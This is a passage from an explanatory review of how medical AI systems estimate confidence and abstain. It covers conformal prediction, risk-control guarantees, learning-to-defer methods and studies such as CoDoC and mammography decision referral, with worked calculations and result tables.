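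Adding the patient's details raised the odds of an inadequate answer by 11%. In one case, the report described no relevant change, but the model's answer mentioned that the patient was 87 and wrongly described a rib fracture.

### Results for a trained decision head

*OmniMed-Jev* compares the decision head with a version of the same model that learned to write its answers. Both trained on 23,558 cases from 15 image collections, and the researchers tested them on 726 other cases. The tasks included naming a tissue or organ class, detecting findings on chest X-rays and estimating measurements such as how much blood the heart pumps with each beat.

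The text version did not output a confidence score directly, so the researchers calculated one from the model's probability of writing each possible answer. The table gives results for this calculated score first and the decision head second. The last column is the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better.

| Task | Accuracy | ECE | Resolution | Risk-coverage area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
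| Tissue and organ classes | 55.0% → 64.0% | 0.259 → 0.081 | 0.094 → 0.086 | 0.202 → 0.135 |
| Chest X-ray findings | 51.7% → 93.5% | 0.298 → 0.011 | 0.078 → 0.010 | 0.247 → 0.013 |
| Measurements | 46.5% → 48.0% | 0.127 → 0.091 | 0.143 → 0.127 | 0.227 → 0.228 |

The decision head was better calibrated on every task, but its effect on choosing which cases to defer is less certain. On measurements, where the two versions were about equally accurate, the area under the risk-coverage curve was almost unchanged. On X-ray findings, most of the apparent gain comes from comparison with a weak baseline, since the reconstructed answers were right barely half the time on yes/no questions.

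The reconstruction also lowered the text version's accuracy on tissue and organ classes. Its written answers were right in 127 of 200 cases, close to the decision head's 128, but the reconstructed probabilities were highest for the right class in only 110. The head also learned from more targets per image, so the improvement can't be attributed to the output format alone. The test cases came from the same collections as the training cases, so performance at another hospital could be worse.

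The decision head also could not reliably indicate that none of its options was right. When the researchers removed the correct option, the head usually picked its next choice. They then added "none" as an option and tested whether a higher probability for it predicted an error. The AUROC was 0.13, far below chance, because "none" got an average probability of 0.40 on correct decisions and 0.17 on wrong ones. The researchers could not explain this. One possibility is that "none" resembles "no", which is the right answer for most X-ray findings.

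### Missing information and the option to abstain

Tahermazandarani and colleagues also tested how models respond when the right answer is unavailable. They replaced the correct option in each of their 500 exam questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Choosing that option counted as abstaining, and any other choice was wrong. The last column is calculated from their figures.

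| Model | Abstained | Wrong with confidence above 0.8 | Share of wrong answers at or below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 42.8% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 42.4% | 33% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 76.0% | under 1% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 18.6% | 77% |

GPT-5 abstained least, but its average confidence fell from 81% on the original questions to 69%. A confidence threshold of 80% would have sent about three-quarters of its wrong answers to a person. It would probably also have deferred many right answers on the original questions, where average confidence was barely above the threshold. The published rates for a fifth model, LLaMA-3-8B, are inconsistent, so the table omits them.

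The test removes an answer option but leaves the patient's details intact, so a model that worked out the correct diagnosis could reasonably reject the statement that the information was insufficient. The results show how models respond when no listed diagnosis fits, which also matters in practice, but not whether they would notice a missing blood test.

In another experiment, the researchers added warnings that clinical details might be incomplete. Stated confidence hardly changed, which they consider a failure of uncertainty awareness. But no details had been removed and accuracy stayed about the same, so there was little reason for confidence to fall.

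Machcha and colleagues took questions from the US medical licensing exam and from AMBOSS, a collection of clinical reasoning questions, and had GPT-4.1-mini delete the patient details needed to answer them. They tested each question with and without those details, and with and without an extra option to abstain.

One study measured a model's uncertainty by how many answer options it needed to keep so that the correct one was among them 90% of the time. Adding the option to abstain increased this number more than deleting information did, but the extra option did not always help, for example with GPT-4.1 in some settings. Larger models did not abstain more reliably. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference, though Qwen models abstained slightly less often when they reasoned before answering.

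Part of this result follows from the design. A model can't choose to abstain on a multiple-choice question without an abstain option, and adding any plausible option gives it one more to keep. The practical advice still holds because an abstain option takes almost no effort to add, but having the option doesn't ensure that the model abstains on the right questions.

Human annotators checked a sample of the questions with deleted details and judged that the model should abstain on 77.55% of them. They agreed with 71.43% of the model's abstentions, but the model abstained on only 13.16% of the questions where they thought it should. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily.

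The percentages fit a sample of 49 questions in which 38 called for abstention and the model abstained on seven, five of them correctly. If so, it abstained on 13% of the questions that called for it and 18% of those that did not. Abstaining at random would have been correct 77.55% of the time on average, compared with 71% for the model. Seven abstentions are too few to show that the model did worse than chance, but they provide no evidence that it recognized which questions lacked essential information.

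## Conformal prediction and other error guarantees

A threshold that worked on past cases can let through too many errors on future ones, partly because the operator chose it for how well it did on those past cases. Conformal prediction and related methods account for this. They use labelled cases to set a threshold with a proven limit on the error rate for future cases from the same source. They work with any confidence signal, but different methods limit different kinds of error, and the best-known one does not limit selective risk.

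### Split conformal prediction with 99 cases

Split conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible diagnoses that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) set out the steps in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Suppose a hospital wants the set to contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time, and it has 99 past cases with known diagnoses that were not used to train the model.

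1. For each past case, compute a score: one minus the probability that the model gave to the right diagnosis. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take as the cutoff the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $n$ is the number of cases and $\alpha$ the tolerated share of misses. Here that is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score.
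4. For a new patient, keep every diagnosis whose score is at or below the cutoff.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. For a model that writes text, the operator must first calculate these probabilities, as in *OmniMed-Jev*.

The proof compares the new patient with the 99 past ones. The new patient's right diagnosis also has a score, although nobody knows it yet. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same source in no special order, this unknown score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in a joint ranking (leaving ties aside). It is at or below the cutoff exactly when it is among the 90 smallest, so

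$$P(\text{right diagnosis in the set}) = \frac{90}{100}.$$

Statisticians call this probability "coverage", but "hit rate" is a safer name here because "coverage" could be mistaken for the share of cases a system accepts.

The system can use the set to decide when to defer. It acts if the set contains a single diagnosis and sends all other cases to a person. With the cutoff above, it would handle three invented patients as follows.

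| Patient | Appendicitis | Diverticulitis | Kidney stone | Set | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.04 | Appendicitis | Accept |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | Appendicitis, diverticulitis | Defer |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | All three | Defer |

With a longer list of diagnoses, the set can also be empty, if none has a probability of at least 0.15. Such a case should go to a person too. If the leading diagnosis has a probability of 0.20 and many others have less than 0.15 each, the set contains only the leading diagnosis, and the system acts on it despite its low probability.

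### What the 90% refers to

The proof relies only on the order of the scores and does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method as free of any assumptions about the model. Suppose a model is so overconfident that it gave the right diagnosis a probability of 0.01 in 15 of the 99 cases. Those cases have a score of 0.99 and fill positions 85 to 99, so the cutoff is 0.99 and the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.01. The hit rate is still 90%, but the sets are larger. Angelopoulos and Bates note that even random scores give a valid hit rate, though the sets are too large to be useful. Set size can therefore measure uncertainty, and Machcha and colleagues used it this way in their tests of abstention.

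The 90% is an average over patients and over possible samples of labelled cases. The true hit rate varies around 90% from one sample to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for samples of 99 cases. With 1,000 cases, it typically lies between 88% and 92%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 cases sufficient for most purposes.

The more serious limitation for deferral is that the average includes the cases sent to a person. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives an example with two possible diagnoses. Both systems below meet a 90% target.

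| | Right diagnosis alone | Both diagnoses | Wrong diagnosis alone | Hit rate | Errors among sets of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 11% |
| System 2 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 100% |

System 2 reaches its hit rate entirely through sets that contain both diagnoses, and every answer it accepts is wrong. In general, the misses could all fall among the accepted cases, so the hit rate implies only that

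$$\text{selective risk} \le \frac{\alpha}{\text{coverage}}.$$

If 40% of cases have a prediction set with only one answer and the coverage target is 90%, up to a quarter of the accepted answers could be wrong.

Mehrtens and colleagues found several publications that kept only prediction sets with a single label to raise accuracy. In their own test on seven types of skin lesion, single-label sets were right more often than the target required. They attribute this to the network's ordinary confidence, which an operator could have used directly. When they grouped the seven types into benign and malignant, the distinction that matters most for treatment, most sets contained both labels and so didn't help the clinician distinguish between them.

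### Methods that bound selective risk

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the conformal method from missed diagnoses to other kinds of loss. If each case has a loss between 0 and $B$, and $\hat R$ is the average loss on $n$ labelled cases, the operator chooses the most permissive setting for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The expected loss on a new case is then at most $\alpha$, provided that a stricter setting never increases the loss on any case.

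A loss of 1 for an accepted wrong answer and 0 for everything else meets this condition, since raising the threshold can only remove accepted errors. With 999 labelled cases and a 2% target, the formula allows 19 accepted errors. The target applies to all cases, including those sent to humans, so if the system accepts only 200 of the 999, 19 errors would be 9.5% of the accepted answers.

Selective risk does not meet the condition, because it can rise as the threshold rises. If the model's most confident answer is wrong, raising the threshold until only that answer remains brings selective risk to 100%. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares two corrections for losses that can rise. Replacing each case's loss with its highest value at any stricter setting preserves the guarantee but makes the system more cautious. Applying the same correction to the average loss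 is less cautious, but the guarantee then holds only in the limit of very many cases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee ultimately depends on stability, meaning that one extra case must hardly change the chosen setting.

Learn-then-Test avoids the problem by testing each threshold separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, start from the hypothesis that a threshold's selective risk exceeds the tolerance $\alpha$, and look for evidence against it. If the threshold accepts $m$ labelled cases and $k$ of them are wrong, the p-value is the probability of seeing so few errors when the true error rate is exactly $\alpha$:

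$$p = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{m-j}.$$

The operator may use the threshold if $p$ is at most $\delta$, the accepted chance of a false guarantee. With $\delta = 0.05$, the probability is at least 95% that the labelled sample leads to a threshold whose selective risk is within tolerance. Certified coverage is the share of cases the system can accept under such a guarantee.

### How many labelled cases a guarantee takes

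Suppose the tolerance is 5%, the confidence level is 95% and none of the accepted labelled cases is wrong. The p-value is then $0.95^m$, and the guarantee requires

$$0.95^m \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4.$$

It therefore takes 59 accepted cases without an error. This holds for a single threshold chosen in advance. An operator who tries 100 thresholds and keeps the one with the best results may simply have picked the luckiest. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing $\delta$ by the number of thresholds, which gives

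$$0.95^m \le \frac{0.05}{100} = 0.0005, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m \ge 148.2,$$

or 149 accepted cases. Each error raises the requirement:

| Errors among accepted labelled cases | Cases needed, one preset threshold | Cases needed, 100 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 149 |
| 1 | 93 | 196 |
| 2 | 124 | 236 |

Only accepted cases count toward the required sample, so if a threshold accepts a quarter of all cases, the operator must label about 600 to get 149 accepted ones. With a 1% error tolerance, the operator needs 299 accepted cases without an error to test one threshold, and 757 to test 100 thresholds.

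In Zhang and colleagues' diagnostic simulation, the threshold of 0.90 accepted 272 cases with three errors. If they had fixed that threshold in advance, the same test would certify an error rate of at most about 2.8% on similar cases. If they chose it as the best of 100 thresholds, the test would narrowly fail to certify even a 5% error rate, with a p-value of 0.00052 against a limit of 0.0005.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe fixed-sequence testing, which avoids the correction. The operator tests thresholds in an order chosen beforehand, usually from strict to permissive, and stops at the first failure, so each test can use the full $\delta$. However, the strictest thresholds accept few cases. With a 5% tolerance, testing would end immediately if the first threshold accepted fewer than 59 cases.

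The test can also be expressed as an upper confidence bound on the error rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) computes this bound at each threshold and selects the most permissive threshold that meets the target. Skipping the correction for multiple thresholds can weaken the guarantee. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) searched 100 thresholds with an uncorrected bound and an error tolerance of 10%. The method should have kept errors within this tolerance in at least 95% of trials, but on science questions they exceeded it in 9% to 11% of trials, depending on the model. Salem and colleagues blame the small number of labelled questions, but the exact bound is valid for any number. The uncorrected search is a more likely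 cause, along with random variation in the test questions used to count the failures.

### Nine confidence scores on medical images

How much such methods can certify depends on the model and its confidence score. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, applied Learn-then-Test to questions about medical images. They tested nine confidence scores on five open vision-language models. The models whose names include a size have 8 to 27 billion parameters. Two scores came from token probabilities, three from further questions to the model, and four from probes trained on ordinary photographs, so a hospital could use these probes without medical labels.

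The researchers split each of three datasets in half, choosing thresholds on one half and testing them on the other. They tried 100 thresholds per score at a confidence level of 95%. GPT-5-mini marked the answers right or wrong and agreed with a human annotator, who was not a clinician, on 96.5% of a sample of free-form answers. The last column of the table gives the largest share of answers that any score could certify at a 20% error tolerance, with one threshold for all five models.

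| Dataset | Questions for choosing thresholds | Mean accuracy | Best AUROC | Best certified coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE (X-ray, CT and MRI) | 1,047 | 60.9% | 0.695 | 11.5% |
| GMAI-MMBench (over forty clinical tasks) | 10,878 | 47.2% | 0.627 | 7.1% |
| PATH-VQA (pathology) | 3,055 | 39.5% | 0.653 | 0 |

The scores with the best ranking and the best calibration did not certify the most. On SLAKE, a probe called BICR had the highest AUROC but certified 6.0%, and a probe called InternalInspector had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), 3.1%, but certified 7.6%. The two scores based on token probabilities certified 11.5%. A guarantee depends on having few errors among the most confident answers, whereas AUROC and ECE average over all answers.

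The pooled figures understate what a hospital with one good model could do, because a pooled threshold has to work for models whose accuracy ranges from 31% to 72% across the datasets. On SLAKE, the best of four scores for each model certified 47.8%, 54.6% and 50.7% of the answers of the three most accurate models. These figures are slightly optimistic, because the researchers picked the best scores after seeing the results.

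Pooling also makes it easy to overstate a guarantee. All five models answered each question and tend to fail on the same ones, so their answers are not independent evidence. Treating them as independent raised BICR's certified coverage on SLAKE from 6.0% to 26.9%, but the resulting threshold violated the 20% tolerance on the test questions.

### Spending labels on the score or the threshold

A hospital can use all of its labelled cases to set the threshold, or use some to retrain the confidence score first. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared the two options for BICR, using half the labels for retraining in the second. Each cell gives two values for certified coverage on SLAKE at a 20% tolerance, the first with all labels used to set the threshold and the second with the retrained probe. Both are averages over five draws of labelled questions.

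| Model | Accuracy | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 72.3% | 5.7% → 43.0% | 30.5% → 70.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.4% | 48.7% → 5.1% | 54.1% → 64.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.6% | 15.0% → 18.9% | 38.2% → 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 51.8% | 0 → 4.2% | 4.4% → 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 47.5% | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| All five pooled | 60.9% | 0 → 9.8% | 6.8% → 37.6% |

With 1,000 labels, retraining raised the pooled figure more than fivefold. With 500, retraining was a poor choice for Qwen3-VL-8B, whose original score already worked well, because it left only 250 labels to certify the threshold. With 250 labels or fewer, no score certified anything for the five models together. On PATH-VQA, using all labels for the threshold never certified anything, while the retrained BICR certified 11.4% with 2,500 labels.

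The SLAKE guarantees cover new questions about the same images, but a hospital needs a guarantee for new patients. SLAKE has about 12 questions per image, and every test image also appears in the half used to choose thresholds. When the researchers counted each image as one unit of evidence, none of the nine original scores certified anything on SLAKE for the five models together, while the retrained BICR still certified 30.6%.

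Part of the gain from retraining comes from learning which questions the models tend to get right. A simple classifier that saw the question but not the image ranked SLAKE answers better than the original BICR, with an AUROC of 0.786 against 0.695. Combined with the original BICR score, it certified 29.2%. A score of this kind may not fall when the image is poor. On GMAI-MMBench, some answers stayed the same when the researchers replaced the medical image with unrelated photographs. None of the trained probes gave those answers significantly lower confidence, even after retraining.

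### Stricter tolerances and uncertified thresholds

An error rate of 20% is too high for most clinical decisions, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues present it only as an illustration. At 10%, none of the pooled tests produced a guarantee, whether the labels were split evenly or all used to set the threshold. Tests on some individual models did, mostly on SLAKE, with up to 26.9% of answers certified. At 5%, none of the 462 combinations of score, model, dataset and number of labels produced a guarantee.

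The 5% error limit is hard to meet partly because the test requires many accepted answers. For single models, the researchers used a bound slightly stricter than the exact binomial test. With 100 thresholds, it requires at least 168 accepted answers even if none is wrong, compared with 149 under the exact test. That is 16% of the labelled half of SLAKE. On GMAI-MMBench it is under 2%, so the likelier obstacle there is that even the models' most confident answers contained too many errors.

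Skipping the guarantee gave worse results than accepting low coverage. A fixed threshold of 0.8, which needs no labels, exceeded the 20% error tolerance in 12 of the 28 combinations of model, dataset and probe in which it accepted any answers. In the worst case, 72.3% of the accepted answers were wrong. Choosing the most permissive threshold with at most 20% errors on the labelled questions was no safer, and exceeded the tolerance on test questions in 409 of 778 cases. We would expect about half to fail, because a threshold that only just meets the tolerance on one sample is as likely as not to exceed it on the next. Certified thresholds exceeded the tolerance in one of 210 cases, with an error rate of 20.3%.

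### Claims in free text

Long written answers have no fixed list of options, so conformal methods for free text often filter claims. A program splits an answer into claims, scores each one and deletes those that score at or below a cutoff. To set the cutoff, the operator takes 99 labelled answers, finds the lowest cutoff for each that would delete all its false claims, and uses the 90th smallest of these values. By the same ranking argument as before, a new answer has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims after filtering.

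An answer with no claims left also meets this standard, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that anything useful remains. Khanmohammadi and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Xu and colleagues on statements about whether an object appears in an image. To keep false statements below 5%, the system had to abstain on more than 80% of all statements. Deleting a true claim can also mislead. If an answer recommends apixaban for atrial fibrillation but loses the warning about mechanical heart valves, the remaining text is accurate but dangerous for some patients.

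Another approach applies the guarantee to a set of answers. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 method called Conformal Language Modeling, which samples responses and rejects some until the set contains at least one acceptable response with the required probability. The set does not show which response is acceptable, so a person still has to choose.

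As with images, how much a system can accept depends on more than its accuracy. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 and Llama-4-Maverick at extracting medical terms from radiology reports. The two were similarly accurate, but at the same error tolerance Llama-4-Maverick had to discard far fewer extractions because its confidence better separated correct extractions from incorrect ones.

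### New hospitals and updated models

All of these guarantees assume that future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. Mehrtens and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails, using networks that detect tumour tissue in microscope images. Conformal sets reached their target hit rate on new images from the three clinics that supplied the training data, but fell short on images from two other clinics. Changing the proportion of tumour images among those from the original clinics also broke the guarantee, for the reasons given earlier for changes in prevalence.

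Recalibration is the usual remedy. After Mehrtens and colleagues set a new cutoff with 1,000 images from the new clinics, the hit rate returned to its target. If only the mix of cases has changed, and the hospital knows the new mix, it can reweight its old labelled cases to match. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that this is necessary because the old cutoff is too low when harder types of case become more common.

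A model update breaks exchangeability even if the patients stay the same, because the new version produces different scores. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), which studies claim filtering in systems that answer from retrieved documents, lists changes in the model and in how users phrase their questions among the causes of failure. An update is easier to correct for than a move to a new hospital, because the operator still has the right diagnoses for the old cases. If the supplier announces the change, the operator can run those cases through the new version and set a new cutoff. Salem and colleagues likewise restored their guarantee by recalibrating after a change of prompt.

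Changing the type of document can matter as much as changing the hospital. In the study of medical terms, the models were underconfident on official drug labels and overconfident on radiology reports, so a cutoff set on drug labels could let through too many errors in radiology reports.

The hospital can't detect such failures from reviewers' results on deferred cases, because those cases had low confidence. It therefore has to review a random sample of accepted cases. Because the threshold is now fixed, finding no errors in 59 recent cases is enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5%. But a system with a true error rate of 1% would pass that check only 55% of the time. Reviewing 181 cases and allowing up to four errors gives the same assurance, and the system with a 1% error rate would pass about 96% of the time.

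### Gaps between groups of patients

Even when exchangeability holds, an average hit rate can hide large differences between groups. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. A method that always includes the right answer for group A and never for group B has an overall hit rate of 90%. In Mehrtens and colleagues' skin-lesion test, the hit rate was above the target for ordinary moles but below it for every other type of lesion, including melanoma.

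Bounds on selective risk have the same weakness. An error rate of 5% among accepted cases could mean 3% for nine-tenths of the patients and 23% for the rest.

The standard response is to calibrate each group separately. This works for groups that the hospital can identify before it acts, such as age bands. Patients with melanoma are harder to protect, because nobody knows beforehand who has it. Each group also needs enough labelled cases. To certify with 95% confidence that the error rate among accepted cases is at most 5% in all five of its groups at once, a hospital needs 90 accepted cases from each group with no errors, or 180 if it tries 100 thresholds per group.

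Salem and colleagues tested a more flexible version that arranges groups in a hierarchy. The system uses the threshold for the most specific group that has a guarantee, falling back on a broader group when a narrower one has none. They compared it with a single threshold on a set of science questions, using three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and a tolerance of 10%.

| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, group thresholds | Selective risk, one threshold | Selective risk, group thresholds |
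|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.5% |

When the researchers changed the mix of groups, the single threshold exceeded the tolerance in up to 47% of trials. In the comparison above, where the mix stayed the same, the group thresholds never exceeded it in 500 trials for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. However, they lowered coverage by 37 and 22 percentage points, respectively. The selective risk of about 2% suggests that the method deferred many answers it could safely have accepted.

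The researchers in this test grouped cases by difficulty, as measured by the model's own confidence, so the results may not carry over to groups of patients. The single threshold still failed when they measured difficulty with a different model. Falling back on a broader group also weakens the protection for small groups, because their errors are again averaged with those of many other cases. A hospital that can't certify a threshold for a small group could instead send all of that group's cases to a clinician.

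## Learning to defer: comparing the model with the human reviewer

A confidence threshold is based only on the model, even if it has a statistical guarantee. But handing a case to a person reduces errors only if that person is more likely than the model to get it right. A system that learns to defer therefore hands over a case when the human's expected error is lower than the model's, whether or not the model's confidence is low. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced this approach in 2018. Chow's rule is the special case in which every review carries the same fixed penalty.

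### Four kinds of case

In the invented example below, the model is calibrated, the confidence threshold is 0.80 and all errors are equally harmful.

| Kind of case | Cases | Model's error rate | Reviewer's error rate | Confidence threshold | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 600 | 2% | 5% | Accept | Accept |
| Model unsure, reviewer reliable | 150 | 40% | 10% | Defer | Defer |
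| Hard for both | 150 | 40% | 50% | Defer | Accept |
| Model fairly sure, reviewer better | 100 | 10% | 2% | Accept | Defer |

The model alone would make 142 errors and the reviewers alone 122. The confidence threshold leads to 112 errors and 300 reviews, while learning to defer leads to 89 errors and 250 reviews.

The rule has a weakness in cases that are hard for both the model and the reviewer. It leaves these cases with the model because the model's error rate is 40% and the reviewer's is 50%, so 60 wrong answers take effect without review. In practice a hospital might order another test or ask a specialist, but the rule is limited to the options its designers gave it.

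The rule can also include a penalty for each review. If that penalty is a tenth of the penalty for an error, deferral is worthwhile only when it lowers the error rate by more than 10 percentage points. The cases in the last row then stay with the model, because the reviewer's advantage there is only 8 points.

### The training objective and its data

The standard training method comes from Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. Let $x$ be the information the model has about a case, $y$ the right answer and $m$ the human's decision. The model answers $h(x)$, and $r(x)$ is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it does not. The aim is to minimize the share of wrong final decisions:

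$$L = P\bigl(h(x) \ne y,\ r(x)=0\bigr) + P\bigl(m \ne y,\ r(x)=1\bigr).$$

This share is lowest if the model always gives the most probable answer and the system defers whenever

$$P(m = y \mid x) \;\ge\; \max_k P(y = k \mid x).$$

The left side is the human's chance of being right on such a case, and the right side is the model's.

A neural network can't easily minimize $L$ directly, because each decision counts as either right or wrong, with nothing in between. Mozannar and Sontag therefore add "defer" to the model's list of possible answers and train it with the loss

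$$-\ln p_y(x) \;-\; \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\ln p_{\text{defer}}(x).$$

The first term rewards probability on the right answer. The second rewards probability on "defer", but only in cases where the human was right.

Suppose that among cases that look alike to the model, a share $\eta_k$ has the right answer $k$, and the human gets a share $a$ right. The average loss is then lowest at

$$p_k = \frac{\eta_k}{1+a}, \qquad p_{\text{defer}} = \frac{a}{1+a}.$$

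Both probabilities have the same denominator, so "defer" gets the highest probability exactly when $a$ is larger than every $\eta_k$. When the model is unsure and the reviewer is reliable, as in the table's second row, the model's best answer gets $0.6/1.9 = 0.32$ and "defer" gets $0.9/1.9 = 0.47$. When the case is hard for both, these probabilities are 0.40 and 0.33, so the model answers.

This result assumes a model flexible enough to learn any pattern. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that with a restricted family of models, training with losses of this type may fail to find an error-free combination of model and deferral rule, even if the family contains one.

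Training requires the input, the right answer and the human's decision for each past case, and the human decisions are often the scarcest. Mozannar and Sontag tested a way to fill in missing decisions, using 5,000 small photographs with human labels and 50,000 without. They trained a second classifier to predict when the human would be wrong and used its predictions in place of the missing data. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for a simulated average annotator working alone. A simpler method, which trained the model and the predictor of human accuracy separately and then compared their confidence, reached 95.1%.

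Joint training lets a model concentrate on cases that people find difficult, which helps most when data is scarce. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert, joint training was 70.1% accurate, compared with 62.3% for the simpler method. The two methods performed almost equally well at detecting offensive tweets.

Combining a model with a fair reviewer can also produce a system that is less fair than either alone. In the tweet experiment, the classifier's false-alarm rate was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. The gap was 3 points for a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups, but 45 points when the simpler method combined the classifier and the reviewer.

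The model's uncertainty can still improve a learned deferral rule. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added uncertainty to a system for detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. The system then deferred 36% of patients instead of 69%, at the same overall performance.

### CoDoC: a deferral rule for finished image classifiers

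A hospital usually can't retrain a diagnostic product it has bought. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, which works with an unmodified product because it uses only the product's confidence score. The products tested were image classifiers for mammograms and chest X-rays, not language models.

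For each past case, CoDoC needs the classifier's score, the true diagnosis and the clinician's decision. It estimates how accurate the classifier and the clinicians are at each score, and defers to clinicians in the score ranges where they do better. An adjustable weight sets the balance between missed disease and false alarms. CoDoC also smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. With fewer than 1,000 past cases, smoothing worked better on new patients than choosing the thresholds that did best on past cases, but with large datasets the results were nearly identical.

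The main test used old mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including those that appeared up to 39 months later, that the reading found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reading cleared.

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 62.7% | 92.8% |
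| Two radiologists, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Classifier alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with two radiologists, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with two radiologists, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

With the specificity setting, CoDoC did slightly better than two radiologists on both measures while reducing human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. The sensitivity setting found more cancers but lowered specificity by one point, or about ten more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. Dvijotham and colleagues treated this as no worse than double reading because they allowed a margin of five points.

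At a US hospital with a different classifier, CoDoC raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% and roughly halved the number of readings, while matching the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%. The test set contained only about 30 cancers, so each missed cancer lowers sensitivity by about 3 points.

CoDoC can also respond to differences between patient groups without data on which group a patient belongs to. In the UK data, it deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the classifier was less reliable than the radiologists, although it never received the patients' ages.

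Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC with five commercial products that use chest X-rays to decide who needs a laboratory test for tuberculosis, using data from 23,954 people in Bangladesh. For three products, deferring about a quarter to a third of the cases to radiologists improved specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. CoDoC did not improve results for the two best products.

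To find out whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers allowed CoDoC up to ten separate score ranges for deferral and trained it on the test data itself. Even then, it barely improved on the two products alone. There was almost no range of scores in which sending cases to the radiologists would have helped. A rule that used more information than the score might still have found cases worth deferring.

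### Decision referral in mammography

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a similar design called decision referral, also with an image classifier. The software classifies exams that score below a lower threshold as normal and those that score above an upper one as suspicious, and a radiologist decides the rest. The researchers chose the thresholds by calculating how accurate the software and the radiologists would be together on past exams.

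A simulation then tested the system on 82,851 exams from two German screening sites that had not supplied training data. The classifier alone was worse than the average radiologist, with a sensitivity of 84.6% against 87.2% and a specificity of 91.3% against 93.4%. But a model that is worse overall can still help if it is better on the cases it keeps. Combining the classifier with the radiologist raised sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0 point over the radiologist alone, while the software correctly cleared 63% of exams.

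The comparison may not hold for all cancers, because the data included only those that the screening programme had detected. Cancers that both radiologists missed therefore could not count against them or in favour of the software. Vara, the company that makes the software, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

The PRAIM study followed the software's use in routine German screening of 461,818 women at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Radiologists still read every exam, so the software's output was only advisory. The software marked some exams as normal in the radiologist's worklist. If a radiologist judged an exam unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist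 to look again.

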